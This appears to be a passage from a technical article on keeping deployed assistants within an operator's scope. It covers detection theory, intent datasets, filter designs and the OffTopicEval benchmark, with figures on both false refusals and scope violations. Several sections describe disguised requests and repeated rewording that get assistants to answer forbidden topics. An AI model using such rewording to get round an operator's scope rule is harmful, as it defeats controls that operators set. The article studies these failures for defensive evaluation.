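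These designs would help the bank with requests for poems, which presumably land far from its examples, but a mortgage question may land among them. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that this kind of failure occurs because a classifier learns only what it needs to separate its known classes. They trained a network on photographs of aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tried to detect dogs by their distance from the training examples in the network's internal representation. The AUROC was 0.537, barely above chance, because separating cats from trucks had not required any feature that separates cats from dogs. Likewise, a classifier trained to tell fee questions from lost-card questions may learn to look for words about charges and ignore which product the charge is for.

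### Openness

Scheirer and colleagues also proposed a number for how open a recognition problem is. It compares the classes available in training with the classes that appear in testing. Geng, Huang and Chen (2018), in *Recent Advances in Open Set Recognition*, found that the original formula can give a negative value when a system has to recognize only some of its training classes, and corrected it to

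openness = 1 − √(2·N_train / (N_train + N_test)).

If the bank trains a gate on its three card topics and tests it on those three plus 27 others, the openness is 1 − √(6/33), or about 57%. A test with no new topics has an openness of zero, and the value approaches 100% as the number of new topics grows.

Openness suits tests better than deployed assistants, because nobody can count the topics that customers might raise. The count also depends on whether the bank treats mortgages as one topic or splits them into rates, applications and arrears. Most importantly, the formula doesn't account for how similar the new topics are to the known ones. A test with 27 kinds of poem as its new topics has the same openness, 57%, as a test with 27 other banking products, although the second is likely to be much harder.

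### What in-scope examples can guarantee

For ordinary classification, learning theory offers guarantees that hold whatever the data look like: with enough examples, a suitable algorithm comes close to the best classifier in a given class. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, asked whether this is also true of a learner that sees only in-scope examples. A problem D consists of a distribution of in-scope requests, a distribution of out-of-scope requests and the share of each in the traffic. The learner receives a sample S of n in-scope requests and outputs a gate A(S), whose average loss on the traffic is R_D(A(S)). Detection is learnable for a collection of problems if some algorithm satisfies

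E[R_D(A(S)) − inf R_D(h)] ≤ ε(n), with ε(n) → 0,

for every D in the collection. The infimum is the lowest loss that any gate h in the chosen class can achieve, and the expectation is over samples.

If the collection contains every possible problem, no algorithm can do this unless all the gates in the class make the same accept-or-decline decisions. The cause is overlap between in-scope and out-of-scope requests. Suppose 10% of each consist of the same sentence, "What are your fees?", which some customers ask about a card (in scope) and others about a mortgage (out of scope). The best gate accepts the sentence when out-of-scope requests are rare and declines it when they make up most of the traffic. The learner gets the same card questions in both cases, so it cannot tell which gate to produce.

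Fang and colleagues then removed the overlap by requiring that no region contain both kinds of request. Detection is still not learnable for many classes of gate, including some simple enough to learn in ordinary classification. For gates built from fully connected neural networks, they prove that a large enough network makes detection learnable in this setting if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite.

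A chat box with a length limit accepts only finitely many requests, but there are still too many to cover with examples. Without further assumptions, a learner cannot safely accept a request it has not seen, so in the worst case it needs about as many examples as there are possible requests. With just 26 letters and a space, there are about 10^143 strings of 100 characters.

The choice of threshold does not cause these failures. Fang and colleagues prove similar impossibility results for AUROC, which measures performance across all thresholds. They conclude that nobody should expect one detection algorithm to work everywhere.

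Franc and colleagues extend the negative result to a system that must also decline inputs it would probably get wrong, while keeping a minimum acceptance rate. Their theorem covers any class that contains at least two different rules for when to answer. Without assumptions about the distributions, training on in-scope data alone cannot guarantee a nearly optimal system, no matter how many examples there are.

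Suppose two banks have assistants that should answer only card questions, and both receive the same card questions. Each assistant must answer 90% of them, so it can reject up to 10% to reduce the number of out-of-scope questions it answers. The first bank's customers also ask about mortgages, so its assistant should reject the fee questions that most resemble mortgage questions. The second bank's customers also ask about travel insurance, so its assistant should reject questions about cards lost abroad. An algorithm given only the card questions cannot make the right choice for both banks.

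The best rule depends on the density ratio g, which involves the out-of-scope requests as well as the in-scope ones, so even a perfect model of the in-scope requests would not solve the problem. Li, Lu and colleagues illustrate this with two bell curves of equal width, one for familiar inputs centred at 0 and one for foreign inputs centred at 2. A model of the familiar inputs alone would reject −3 before 1.5, because −3 is rarer among them. But −3 is about 3,000 times rarer still among foreign inputs, while 1.5 is 2.7 times as common among foreign inputs as among familiar ones, so the best rule rejects 1.5 first.

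### Assumptions that make rejection possible

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, found more room for positive results by separating two kinds of guarantee. Under the stronger one, uniform learnability, an operator can calculate in advance how many examples will bring the error below a target. Under the weaker one, non-uniform learnability, the algorithm still reaches the target and stops, but the number of examples depends on the data it meets. Their main results are:

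| Assumption | Non-uniform guarantee | Uniform guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| The regions of in-scope and out-of-scope requests do not overlap | No | No |
| A gap of known width separates the two regions | Yes | Yes, if the in-scope region also has a known maximum size |
| The regions do not overlap, and one kind of request has a smooth density | Yes | Yes, if the in-scope region also has a known maximum size |
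| The regions do not overlap, and the in-scope region is convex | No, in two or more dimensions | No |
| As in the row above, and the in-scope distribution is continuous | Yes | No, even if the in-scope region has a known maximum size |

The first row fails because out-of-scope requests can be arbitrarily close to in-scope ones. Any finite set of card questions fits infinitely many scopes, including some that exclude a request very similar to an example. A learner that accepts requests similar to its examples therefore risks many violations, but if it accepts only the examples themselves, it refuses nearly everything.

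Garov and Chaudhuri also give a lower bound on the error. If a share α of requests is out of scope, and wrongly accepting a request counts the same as wrongly rejecting one, every learning rule has an expected error of at least α(1 − α) on some problem without overlap. At α = 5%, the bound is 4.75%. A gate that accepts everything has an error of 5%, so no learning rule can guarantee an improvement of more than 0.25 percentage points over having no gate.

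If every out-of-scope request is more than a distance τ from every in-scope one, the gate can accept all requests within τ of its example card questions without accepting any that are out of scope. It will still refuse card questions that are more than τ from every example, but their share shrinks as the bank adds examples.

If the in-scope region is also bounded, the bank can work out how many examples it needs. If card questions lie on a line between 0 and 10 and τ is 1, the line divides into ten cells of length 1. One example in a cell is enough for the gate to accept the whole cell, since no two points in it are more than 1 apart. A cell that holds a share p of card questions stays empty after n examples with probability (1 − p)^n, so it adds at most p(1 − p)^n to the expected share of card questions that are falsely refused. This is never more than 1/(2.718n), so the total for ten cells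 is at most 10/(2.718n), which is 3.7% for 100 examples.

On an unbounded line, card questions could be spread over any number of cells, so no fixed number of examples would be enough. Having many dimensions causes a similar problem in practice. With ten cells to a side, a 20-dimensional space has 10^20 cells, and text vectors often have hundreds of dimensions. Real card questions probably occupy only a small part of that space, but the theorem does not establish how small.

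The smooth-density assumption has a similar effect to assuming a gap between in-scope and out-of-scope requests. If the density of out-of-scope requests can rise only gradually from zero, few of them can be very close to an in-scope request, so small balls around the in-scope examples contain few out-of-scope requests. Assuming convexity, which means that every point between two in-scope points is also in scope, may not help, because the in-scope requests might lie almost entirely on the rim of a circle. A polygon drawn through any finite number of them covers the inside of the circle but misses the rest of the rim.

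These results fit the distinction between far and near out-of-scope requests. Fang and colleagues also show that detection is learnable when there is a gap between in-scope and out-of-scope requests, given a suitable class of gates and a bounded input space. When the two are very similar, they suspect that the regions may overlap, and they call a theory of these near cases an open question. The smooth-density result is a partial answer, but the bank has no obvious way to check that its customers' requests meet the smoothness condition.

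In-scope examples do support one guarantee, a limit on false refusals, without any assumption about out-of-scope requests. Suppose the bank scores 199 fresh card questions by how unfamiliar they look and blocks any later request that scores above the 190th lowest. A new card question from the same distribution is equally likely to take any of the 200 places in the combined ranking. It is blocked only if it takes one of the top ten, so the chance of a false refusal is 10/200, or 5%. *Conformal Inference for Open-Set and Imbalanced Classification* (2025) uses related methods to give finite-sample guarantees when new classes can appear, and says that most earlier open-set work offered none. The bank's calculation uses no out-of-scope requests, so the same threshold could block all mortgage questions or none.

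### Training on examples to refuse

The learnability theorems concern a learner that has no out-of-scope examples, but an operator can collect some. The natural way to use them is to add a class for "anything else". Li, Lu and colleagues trained an image classifier on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of the extra class. It recognized bottles and cans, which resemble cups, as foreign, but did poorly on hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. By analogy, training a bank's gate to refuse poems and recipes does little to make it refuse mortgage questions.

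A broader collection of foreign examples should help. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection with Diversification (Provably)* (2024) compares a detector trained on one set of such examples with a detector trained on a more diverse set that includes the first. It proves that the upper bound on the second detector's error is no higher than the first's. But reducing the upper bound does not ensure a lower actual error, and the bank cannot use the theorem to choose which topics to add.

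### What the theorems do not cover

The impossibility theorems rule out guarantees that hold for every distribution, but they do not imply that a particular gate will fail on a particular bank's traffic. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that detection methods may succeed in practice because real data and benchmarks have favourable properties, such as a gap.

Operators also have information that the learner in these theorems lacks, most importantly the scope rule. Two banks might start with the same thousand card questions, although one allows tax questions about cards and the other forbids them. No algorithm could distinguish the two banks using only those examples, but it could if it also had the sentence about tax in each bank's rule. Geng and colleagues put classes that have a description but no training examples in a separate category, and treat them as a different problem from strict open-set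 recognition. Mortgages fall into this category if the bank's rule mentions them. A rule that ends with "decline everything else" also gives the assistant some information about topics its author never considered.

The second source of information is the pretrained model, which has learned from other text how a card differs from a mortgage. This knowledge can separate the two kinds of request where a smaller model would mix them up, but it doesn't always. Li, Lu and colleagues found that larger image models with more training data were better at separating familiar images from similar unfamiliar ones, but improved slowly. For the largest model they tested, even a linear classifier trained on both kinds of image had an AUROC more than five percentage points below perfect.

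The model knows from pretraining what a mortgage is, and it learns from the scope rule that the bank does not want to discuss mortgages. The theorems do not measure how reliably a model combines the two, so they apply most directly to gates trained on in-scope examples alone, and only loosely to an assistant that reads its scope in a system prompt.

The theorems are too optimistic in assuming that requests come from a fixed distribution. A user who is refused a mortgage quote can reword the request and try again. If a gate lets through 1% of reworded mortgage questions and the attempts are independent, a user who makes 100 attempts has a 63% chance of at least one success. Disguised requests also undermine the assumption of a gap, because users word them to be as close as possible to allowed questions. The guarantee for a gate with a gap would still be mathematically correct, but it would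 no longer apply.

### Five predictions

Since the theorems do not settle how real assistants behave, their main use is to suggest where scope limits should fail. Together with the trade-off between answering and refusing, they lead to five predictions:

1. Scope violations become more common as out-of-scope requests come nearer to allowed ones. With a wide gap, a gate can accept generous regions around its examples. As the gap narrows, the same regions begin to include requests that it should decline. The bank's assistant should therefore answer more mortgage questions than requests for poems.

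2. The rejection of unseen topics depends on the variety of the refused examples used in training. Ten thousand mortgage questions should do less to stop requests for recipes than a smaller collection that covers many subjects. The examples should help most with topics that resemble them.

3. A threshold set on in-scope traffic limits false refusals but promises nothing about violations. If the card questions stay the same, the false refusal rate should stay near its target even when customers begin to ask about new subjects. The violation rate could rise to any level.

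4. If a system's ability to tell the two kinds of request apart does not change, more refusals cost acceptance. A stricter threshold or a sterner prompt should then stop more mortgage questions only by turning away more card questions.

5. The model's confidence in its answer is a poor sign of whether a request is in scope. A gate that relies on it should pass a simple mortgage question and block a complicated question about card fees.

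## Experiments with filters that screen requests

Before large language models, companies built chatbots around a fixed list of intents, such as checking a balance or booking a flight. Most training datasets contained only requests that matched an intent, so researchers could not measure how chatbots handled other requests. *An Evaluation Dataset for Intent Classification and Out-of-Scope Prediction* (Larson, Mahendran and colleagues, 2019) introduced a dataset to measure this, now called CLINC150. It contains 22,500 short queries for 150 intents in ten domains, including banking, travel and cooking, and 1,200 that match none of the intents.

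Some of the out-of-scope queries are mistakes by crowd workers who were trying to write in-scope ones. The rest came from prompts about topics on sites such as Quora and Wikipedia. Only about 69% of the queries that workers wrote for these prompts were out of scope, so someone who knew all 150 intents had to check them. The resulting queries, such as "how are my sports teams doing", read like the in-scope ones.

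The best classifier, a fine-tuned version of the language model BERT, named the right intent for about 96% of in-scope queries. It caught only 40% of out-of-scope queries when it learned an extra "out of scope" class from 100 examples, and 52% when it rejected queries on which it had low confidence. Training the extra class on 250 examples raised the 40% to 59%. No system caught more than 66% of out-of-scope queries. Larson and colleagues added 14,750 Wikipedia sentences to the 250 examples, which helped some classifiers and hurt others.

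Banking77, the other standard test, contains 13,083 questions from bank customers, each labeled with one of 77 intents. Researchers treat some intents as allowed and the rest as forbidden, which gives them out-of-scope requests that closely resemble in-scope ones. *A Multi-cluster Boundary Learning Method for Out-of-Scope Intent Detection via MiniLM Embedding* (2026) still uses both datasets.

### How the SCOPE gate works

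A language model processes a request in a stack of layers, and each layer produces a vector for every word or word fragment. The SCOPE gate of Li and colleagues takes the vector z(x) that one layer produces for the last fragment of request x, and computes

S(x) = sigmoid(w·z(x) + b).

The weights w and the constant b come from a logistic regression, called a linear readout, fitted to in-scope examples and a sample of out-of-scope ones. Li and colleagues fit one for every layer and keep the layer with the highest AUROC on further out-of-scope examples. The language model doesn't change, and the gate adds only about 1.5% to the model's processing time per request.

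They then set the threshold on M fresh in-scope requests, at the score that a share ε of them exceed. If later in-scope requests come from the same distribution, the probability of a false refusal is at most

ε + 1/(M + 1).

With ε = 0.05 and M = 999, the bound is 0.05 + 0.001 = 0.051. The first term comes from the ranking argument used for the bank's 199 card questions, and the second allows for rounding.

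The bound holds on average over possible calibration samples, so a particular gate can reject more in-scope queries than it allows. In one set of tests with a 5% target, the gate rejected 8.6% of in-scope queries from the banking part of CLINC150 and 1.4% of those from Banking77. The bound also does not limit scope violations.

The last part of SCOPE is a running test of whether the gate rejects a stream of requests more often than it would reject in-scope traffic. The test keeps an evidence score that starts at 1. Each rejection multiplies the score by p₁/0.051 and each acceptance multiplies it by (1 − p₁)/0.949, where p₁ is a rejection rate chosen in advance. With the default of p₁ = 0.30, the multipliers are 5.88 and 0.74. If the gate rejects a request, accepts one and then rejects two, the score goes to 5.9, 4.3, 25.5 and 150. Li and colleagues certify the stream once the score reaches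 100.

If the gate rejects 5.1% of in-scope requests, the average multiplier on in-scope traffic is 0.051 × 5.88 + 0.949 × 0.74, which is 1, so the evidence does not grow on average. The probability that it ever reaches 100 is then at most 1%, however often the operator checks.

A certificate can be issued even if the gate misses most out-of-scope requests. With the default settings, the evidence tends to grow when the gate rejects more than about 15% of a stream. The test can also miss problems in mixed traffic. If 5% of the bank's requests were out of scope and the gate caught them all, it would reject only about 10% of the total, and the evidence would tend to shrink. A smaller p₁ makes the test more sensitive to such weak signals.

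### Six tests of the same gate

Li and colleagues compared the linear readout with several other scores computed from the same layer. One is the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a request's vector lies from the average in-scope vector, allowing for how much in-scope vectors vary in each direction. The table shows the AUROC of both scores and the share of test requests that each rejected at a threshold calibrated for 5% false refusals.

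| In-scope set | Test requests | Readout: AUROC | Readout: rejected | Distance: AUROC | Distance: rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | Texts from a translation dataset | 1.00 | 100% | 1.00 | 100% |
| Newsgroup posts | Sentences from a reasoning dataset | 0.75 | 40% | 0.84 | 0% |
| CLINC150 travel queries | CLINC150 banking queries | 0.98 | 94% | 0.99 | 92% |
| 38 Banking77 intents | The other 39 intents | 0.45 | 4% | 0.70 | 18% |
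| The same 38 intents | Paraphrases of allowed questions | 0.60 | 13% | 1.00 | 100% |
| Film reviews | More film reviews | 0.50 | 6% | 0.50 | 5% |

A good filter would reject nearly all the requests in the first four rows and very few in the last two, where the test requests are in scope.

Both scores separate film reviews from translation texts perfectly. With the linear readout, all seven language models had an AUROC close to 1 on this test. But the two datasets differ in both style and subject, so the test may be easier than telling a poem request from a card question in a chat window. The travel and banking queries are a better test of topic because the same kind of crowd worker wrote both. The gate still caught 94% of the banking queries.

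Performance fell sharply when both the in-scope and forbidden questions were about banking. The readout caught 4% of forbidden questions, slightly less than the share of in-scope requests it was allowed to reject. The distance score caught 18%, and the running test still certified its stream in 76% of runs. These results fit the prediction that violations increase as out-of-scope requests get closer to in-scope ones.

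The newsgroup test shows that a gate can have a respectable AUROC and still be useless. Suppose 16 of 100 newsgroup posts score as more foreign than every test sentence, and the other 84 score as less foreign than every test sentence. The AUROC is 0.84, but a threshold that rejects only five of the posts is higher than every test sentence's score, so the gate stops none of the test sentences. The readout had a lower AUROC than the distance score but caught 40% of the test sentences, although that figure varied a lot between runs.

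Li and colleagues used the language model Qwen2.5-14B to paraphrase 500 Banking77 questions without changing their intent. The distance score rejected every paraphrase, although its threshold was set for 5% false refusals. That rate was guaranteed only for questions from the same distribution as the calibration questions, and the paraphrases came from a different one. In Banking77, the score was therefore far more sensitive to wording than to intent. Because one model wrote all the paraphrases, the score may have reacted to that model's style and might reject fewer rewordings by customers. Whether a change in wording should ever count against a request depends on how the operator defines the scope.

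### Two results for the same bank questions

The AUROC of 0.958 given earlier for the linear readout on Banking77 comes from Li and colleagues' main comparison of detectors, whereas the table above gives 0.45. A lack of training examples from the forbidden intents does not explain the lower score, because the paper's appendix lists out-of-scope Banking77 questions as training data for the readout that scored 0.45. Since the 38 allowed and 39 forbidden intents account for all 77, those questions must have come from the same forbidden intents as the test.

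The choice of language model probably does not explain the gap either. The main comparison used Llama 2 7B, and the table with the 0.45 result does not list its model. But Li and colleagues report that for all their models, including Llama 2 7B, the AUROC was much lower on this split than on the three broader boundaries.

The paper does not explain the discrepancy. An AUROC below 0.5 is odd for a classifier trained on the intents in the test, so the two experiments may differ in some way that the paper does not report. A third result agrees with the higher figure. In it, a calibrated gate caught 94% of forbidden Banking77 questions while rejecting 1.4% of allowed ones.

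The distance score is more consistent, with an AUROC of 0.67 in the main comparison and 0.70 in the table above. An operator could reasonably expect a similar result on closely related intents. The published results for a linear readout vary too much to predict how one would perform, so the operator would have to test one on its own questions.

### Confidence as a gate

The main comparison also tested maximum softmax probability, a standard confidence score that takes the highest probability in the model's output. Its results were much worse than the readout's:

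| In-scope set | Confidence: AUROC | Confidence: in-scope requests rejected | Readout: AUROC | Readout: in-scope requests rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 0.64 | 94% | 1.00 | 0% |
| Newsgroup posts | 0.80 | 67% | 0.99 | 0% |
| CLINC150 banking | 0.89 | 50% | 1.00 | 0% |
| CLINC150 travel | 0.91 | 41% | 1.00 | 0% |
| Banking77 | 0.47 | 97% | 0.96 | 18% |

The rejection columns show the percentage of legitimate requests a filter would turn away when set to catch 95% of out-of-scope requests. Even in its best test, the confidence score would turn away 41%. The Energy score had an AUROC of 0.56 with film reviews and 0.92 with CLINC150 travel queries.

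This supports the prediction that confidence is a poor sign of scope, but the experiment does not test it directly, because these scores measure the model's confidence before it has written an answer. The comparison also favours the readout, because only the readout was trained on out-of-scope examples.

### A gate that learns only from in-scope examples

Shaheen and Mendelson (2026), in *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions*, built a gate that needs no out-of-scope examples. It uses sparse autoencoders, networks that convert a layer's vector into a long list of features, almost all of them zero. Many features correspond to recognizable concepts, such as business acquisitions. The gate keeps the ten strongest features in each layer and learns which ones tend to follow one another from layer to layer.

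For two adjacent layers, let C(i, j) be the number of in-scope examples in which feature i is active in the earlier layer and feature j in the later one. Let N(i) be the sum of these counts over all j, and D the number of features in a layer, about 16,000. The gate estimates the probability of moving from i to j as

p(j | i) = (C(i, j) + α) / (N(i) + αD),

where the constant α keeps pairs that never occurred from having a probability of zero. A request's score is the average of −log p(j | i) over its active pairs and layers. If "fees" usually leads to "payment cards" in the bank's examples, a mortgage question in which "fees" leads to "home loans" gets a higher score.

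Shaheen and Mendelson tested the gate on two sizes of Google's Gemma 2 model, with 2 and 9 billion parameters. They compared it with a likelihood ratio, which measures how much more probable a text becomes after the model has been fine-tuned on in-scope examples. The AUROCs were:

| Test | Feature gate, 2B | Feature gate, 9B | Likelihood ratio, 2B | Likelihood ratio, 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Far: newsgroup posts against four other datasets (average) | 0.96 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
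| Near: one AG News topic against the other three (average) | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Near: five intents from Snips, a set of assistant commands, against two others | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Near: CLINC150's 150 intents against its out-of-scope queries | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.85 |

On CLINC150, the feature gate would have to reject 83% of in-scope queries with the smaller model, or 48% with the larger one, to catch 95% of out-of-scope queries. Shaheen and Mendelson think the features are too coarse for 150 narrow intents, so that different intents activate many of the same features. The in-scope set is also broad, ranging from food storage to bank transfers. A card-support assistant would have a narrower scope, which might make out-of-scope queries easier to detect.

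Topic similarity alone does not determine the results of these tests. With the 2B model, the gate did better on one of the near AG News splits (0.98) than on IMDB film reviews (0.92), which are supposed to be far from newsgroup posts.

Some of the errors are also debatable. Shaheen and Mendelson trained the gate on business news and examined the science and technology articles it accepted with the highest confidence. Most were about finance, including reports on Intel's higher profit and a quarterly loss at the computer maker Gateway. When the gate was trained on science and technology news instead, it accepted business articles about software and telecom networks. An editor could defend many of these decisions, although the dataset's labels count them as mistakes.

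### Training on artificial outsiders

Developers can also train a filter on out-of-scope examples that they did not collect from customers. In *DROID*, Rashwan, Zawbaa and colleagues (2025) created some by averaging the vectors of two in-scope requests with different intents, using random weights, and took others from a collection of general-knowledge questions. Their system converts each request into vectors with two encoders, one general and one adapted to chatbot queries. A small classifier then labels the request with a known intent or as "out of scope", and the system rejects the request if the highest probability among the known intents is below 0.7.

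They trained DROID on 25%, 50% or 75% of a dataset's intents and treated the rest as unknown. On Banking77, its F1 scores (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) were higher than those of DA-ADB, the best of the older methods in the comparison:

| Share of intents known | DROID: known intents | DROID: unknown | DA-ADB: known intents | DA-ADB: unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 85.0% | 96.6% | 73.1% | 86.6% |
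| 50% | 87.9% | 94.4% | 82.5% | 81.9% |
| 75% | 89.1% | 91.2% | 85.9% | 69.4% |

Rashwan and colleagues report the "absence of a marked trade-off" between known and unknown intents. This is compatible with the prediction that a filter that refuses more requests will also accept fewer known intents. DROID represents requests differently from the older methods, so it can handle both known and unknown intents better than they do and still face a trade-off between the two.

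They also found that adding the threshold improved detection of unknown intents on CLINC150, while the F1 for known intents stayed at about 91–92%. But F1 can stay the same even when false refusals rise. Suppose a system accepts 95 of 100 card questions and 10 forbidden questions. With a stricter threshold, it accepts 90 card questions and 4 forbidden questions. The F1 for card questions is about 93% both times, although false refusals double from 5 to 10.

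The Banking77 test is also easier than it looks, because Rashwan and colleagues added CLINC150's 1,200 out-of-scope queries to every test set, and most of those have nothing to do with banking. These 1,200 queries make up about a third of the unknown requests when 25% of the Banking77 intents are known, and about 60% when 75% are. The validation set used to tune the threshold also contained 221 general-knowledge questions, although the paper describes the threshold as tuned on in-scope data alone.

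### Language models as gates

An operator with no training data can ask a small language model to sort requests. Šléher, Brach and colleagues (2026), in *Influence of Prompt Engineering on Small Language Models for Guarded Query Routing*, gave 22 models the task of labelling each query as law, finance, healthcare or out of scope. They then tried to improve seven of the models by rewriting the prompt, including by adding worked examples. These are some of the results:

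| Model | Prompt | In-scope queries labelled correctly | Out-of-scope queries rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | Standard | 18.1% | 99.97% |
| Granite 4 Tiny 7B | Standard | 37.3% | 99.8% |
| Granite 4 Tiny 7B | With examples | 94.9% | 67.2% |
| Mistral 7B | Standard | 69.5% | 99.3% |
| Mistral 7B | With examples | 87.9% | 94.0% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | Standard | 92.5% | 96.7% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | With examples | 94.5% | 97.0% |

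Llama 3.2 3B rejected nearly all forbidden requests, but testing it only on those would hide its errors on permitted ones. Šléher and colleagues believe that models like this one have the subject knowledge but do not reliably assign one of the permitted labels. Adding examples to the prompt fixed most of that problem for Granite 4 Tiny, but it then let through a third of the out-of-scope queries. Mistral 7B showed a smaller tradeoff of the same kind. Qwen3.5 9B improved slightly on both measures, so better prompts do not always reduce one error by increasing the other, though each figure comes from a single run.

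Five of the seven out-of-scope collections consist of abusive or otherwise unsafe text, which a model may reject for reasons unrelated to scope. The harmless general web questions were among the hardest to reject, and they are closer than unsafe text to what a bank's customers might type.

### Comparing the request with the system prompt

Most of the gates above learn one fixed scope from examples, so an operator who changes the scope must retrain or recalibrate them. Chua, Chan and Khoo (2024), in *A Flexible Large Language Models Guardrail Development Methodology*, trained classifiers that take the system prompt and the user's request as input and estimate the probability that the request is off-topic. One such gate can serve many operators, and it uses the scope rule, which the learners in the impossibility theorems do not have.

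To train the filter, the researchers asked GPT-4o to invent system prompts for many kinds of assistant, with on-topic and off-topic requests for each. GPT-4o produced more than two million pairs of prompts and requests, and they used a small part of them. They built one classifier that encodes the system prompt and the request separately and another that reads them as a single text. Both had an AUROC of 0.99 on 17,201 synthetic pairs held back for testing. Cosine similarity between the system prompt and the request had an AUROC of 0.89 and caught only 42% of off-topic requests at the chosen threshold. The trained classifiers did about as well on pairs written by Gemini, Claude and Llama models.

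Chua and colleagues tested the classifiers on outside data by pairing requests from JailbreakBench, a collection of harmful and harmless requests, with random system prompts. The AUROC fell to 0.92 for the classifier that encodes the texts separately and 0.80 for the other. This is a poor test of scope because a harmless request paired with a random system prompt is usually off-topic too, yet rejecting it appears to count as an error. On three collections of harmful requests, the classifiers caught between 74% and 99%. None of these outside tests contains near out-of-scope requests.

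Half of the synthetic pairs are off-topic, which also makes refusals look more reliable than they would be in use. The better classifier had 99% precision and recall, so it wrongly flagged about 1% of on-topic requests. If only 5% of a bank's traffic were off-topic, about one refusal in six would be a mistake at the same error rates.

Singapore's Government Technology Agency, where two of the three researchers work, has used the off-topic gate internally since September 2024. System owners there typically set the threshold between 0.4 and 0.6. Chua and colleagues do not report error rates from this use, and they warn that real requests may differ considerably from synthetic ones.

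### What the datasets can show about real traffic

These datasets are useful for comparing gates because every gate is tested on the same requests with the same labels. They can also expose weaknesses, such as the distance score rejecting every paraphrase. They are much less useful for predicting how many violations and false refusals a particular operator will see.

Researchers choose the mix of requests in these experiments. In CLINC150's test set, 1,000 of 5,500 queries (18%) are out of scope, but that share depends on how many queries Larson and colleagues collected, not on how often users make out-of-scope requests. The share for a bank's assistant could be far lower or higher.

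The boundaries are artificial too. A bank might exclude mortgages from a card assistant, but it would be unlikely to allow 38 kinds of everyday banking question and forbid 39 others. Splitting Banking77 this way tests fine distinctions of intent, which may be harder than enforcing a sensible scope rule. The far tests are too easy, because a translation dataset is easier to recognize than most out-of-scope messages from a bank's customers.

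Most of the test requests are also single messages from people who are not trying to get past a filter. Rzepka, Muraji and Obayashi did test disguised requests in *Evaluating Lightweight Embedding Guardrails for Cost-Effective Misalignment Mitigation*. They added export-control terms to unrelated questions for an export-control assistant and found that the results depended heavily on which model produced the vectors.

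Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Guardrail*, describe a gate that Uber uses for its customer-facing assistants. They found that a list of allowed requests alone often caused too many false refusals, because nobody could think of every legitimate request in advance. Their gate therefore combines descriptions of what to allow with descriptions of what to block. It first runs on live traffic in "shadow mode", without blocking anything, and legitimate requests missing from the original description are added to the allowed list.

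The gate detected 93.5% of out-of-scope requests on a benchmark that Pal and colleagues built for such assistants, compared with 57.3% for a generic gate based on a language model. Any benchmark of this kind omits the legitimate requests that its designers overlooked, and the trial on live traffic is meant to find them.

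## Experiments with assistants given their scope in a prompt

Instead of using a gate, an operator can write the scope rule into the system prompt and rely on the model to apply it. Lei and colleagues tested how well this works on 20 open-weight models and six closed ones. Newer models have superseded all 26, so the results are better evidence of how scope rules fail than of how often a current assistant would fail.

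### How OffTopicEval works

The benchmark consists of 21 assistants, each defined by a system prompt for a different job. BankHelper, for instance, covers balance inquiries, card activation and general banking questions, and its prompt forbids advice on loans and investments. Other assistants book hotels or schedule medical appointments. Each one receives three kinds of request in English:

- 50 in-scope questions, which GPT-5 wrote from the system prompt. Three people checked them, and only those that all three considered in scope stayed in the test.
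- 3,351 direct out-of-scope questions from MMLU, the same for every assistant.
- 3,351 disguised requests. Llama 3.3 70B reworded each MMLU question to look like a routine task for that particular assistant, without changing what it asks.

The in-scope questions are multiple-choice, like those from MMLU, so a model cannot tell the two sets apart by format. Most direct questions are far out of scope, on subjects such as abstract algebra, prehistory and virology. The benchmark has few undisguised requests that are close to the allowed topics, like the bank's mortgage question.

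To get one refusal rate, Lei and colleagues average the rates for direct and disguised requests. They then take the harmonic mean of that average and the acceptance rate. Llama 3.3 70B answered 99.62% of in-scope questions and declined 69.73% of direct and 4.21% of disguised requests. Its refusal rate is therefore (69.73 + 4.21) / 2 = 36.97%, and its combined score is

2 × 99.62 × 36.97 / (99.62 + 36.97) = 53.93.

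### Open and closed models

These are the English results for seven of the open models and all six closed ones, in percent:

| Model | Combined score | In-scope answered | Direct declined | Disguised declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Open* | | | | |
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.96 | 73.14 | 99.91 | 76.44 |
| Qwen3 235B | 77.77 | 99.05 | 99.32 | 28.70 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 73.33 | 99.32 | 80.42 | 35.82 |
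| Phi-4 15B | 70.30 | 95.14 | 83.74 | 27.75 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 63.78 | 73.71 | 94.22 | 18.21 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 53.93 | 99.62 | 69.73 | 4.21 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 23.84 | 99.52 | 25.47 | 1.62 |
| *Closed* | | | | |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 97.45 | 99.81 | 95.14 | 95.24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97.09 | 94.76 | 99.90 | 99.19 |
| GPT-5 | 89.04 | 99.05 | 98.38 | 63.35 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 79.90 | 96.67 | 98.86 | 37.32 |
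| GPT-4o mini | 77.07 | 64.76 | 97.62 | 92.68 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 60.05 | 99.90 | 7.90 | 77.96 |

The paper's main table covers twelve open models. On average they answered 88% of in-scope questions and declined 70% of direct requests but only 26% of disguised ones. (The paper's text puts the share of direct requests that models failed to decline at 12% in one place and about 36% in another. The table gives 30%.)

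Mistral Small and Qwen3 235B have about the same combined score, but they differ in ways that matter to an operator. Suppose a bank receives 10,000 requests, of which 5% are out of scope and none are disguised. At the rates in the table, Mistral Small would turn away about 2,550 legitimate requests and commit almost no violations, while Qwen3 235B would turn away about 90 and commit three or four violations.

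Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro declined at least 95% of both kinds of out-of-scope request, so a scope rule in a prompt can work well against this set of disguises. But one model wrote all the disguises in advance, using one method. When Lei and colleagues reworked a request further, GPT-5 and Claude Opus answered a coding question that their system prompts excluded. A persistent user can also change the wording after each refusal, which the benchmark does not measure.

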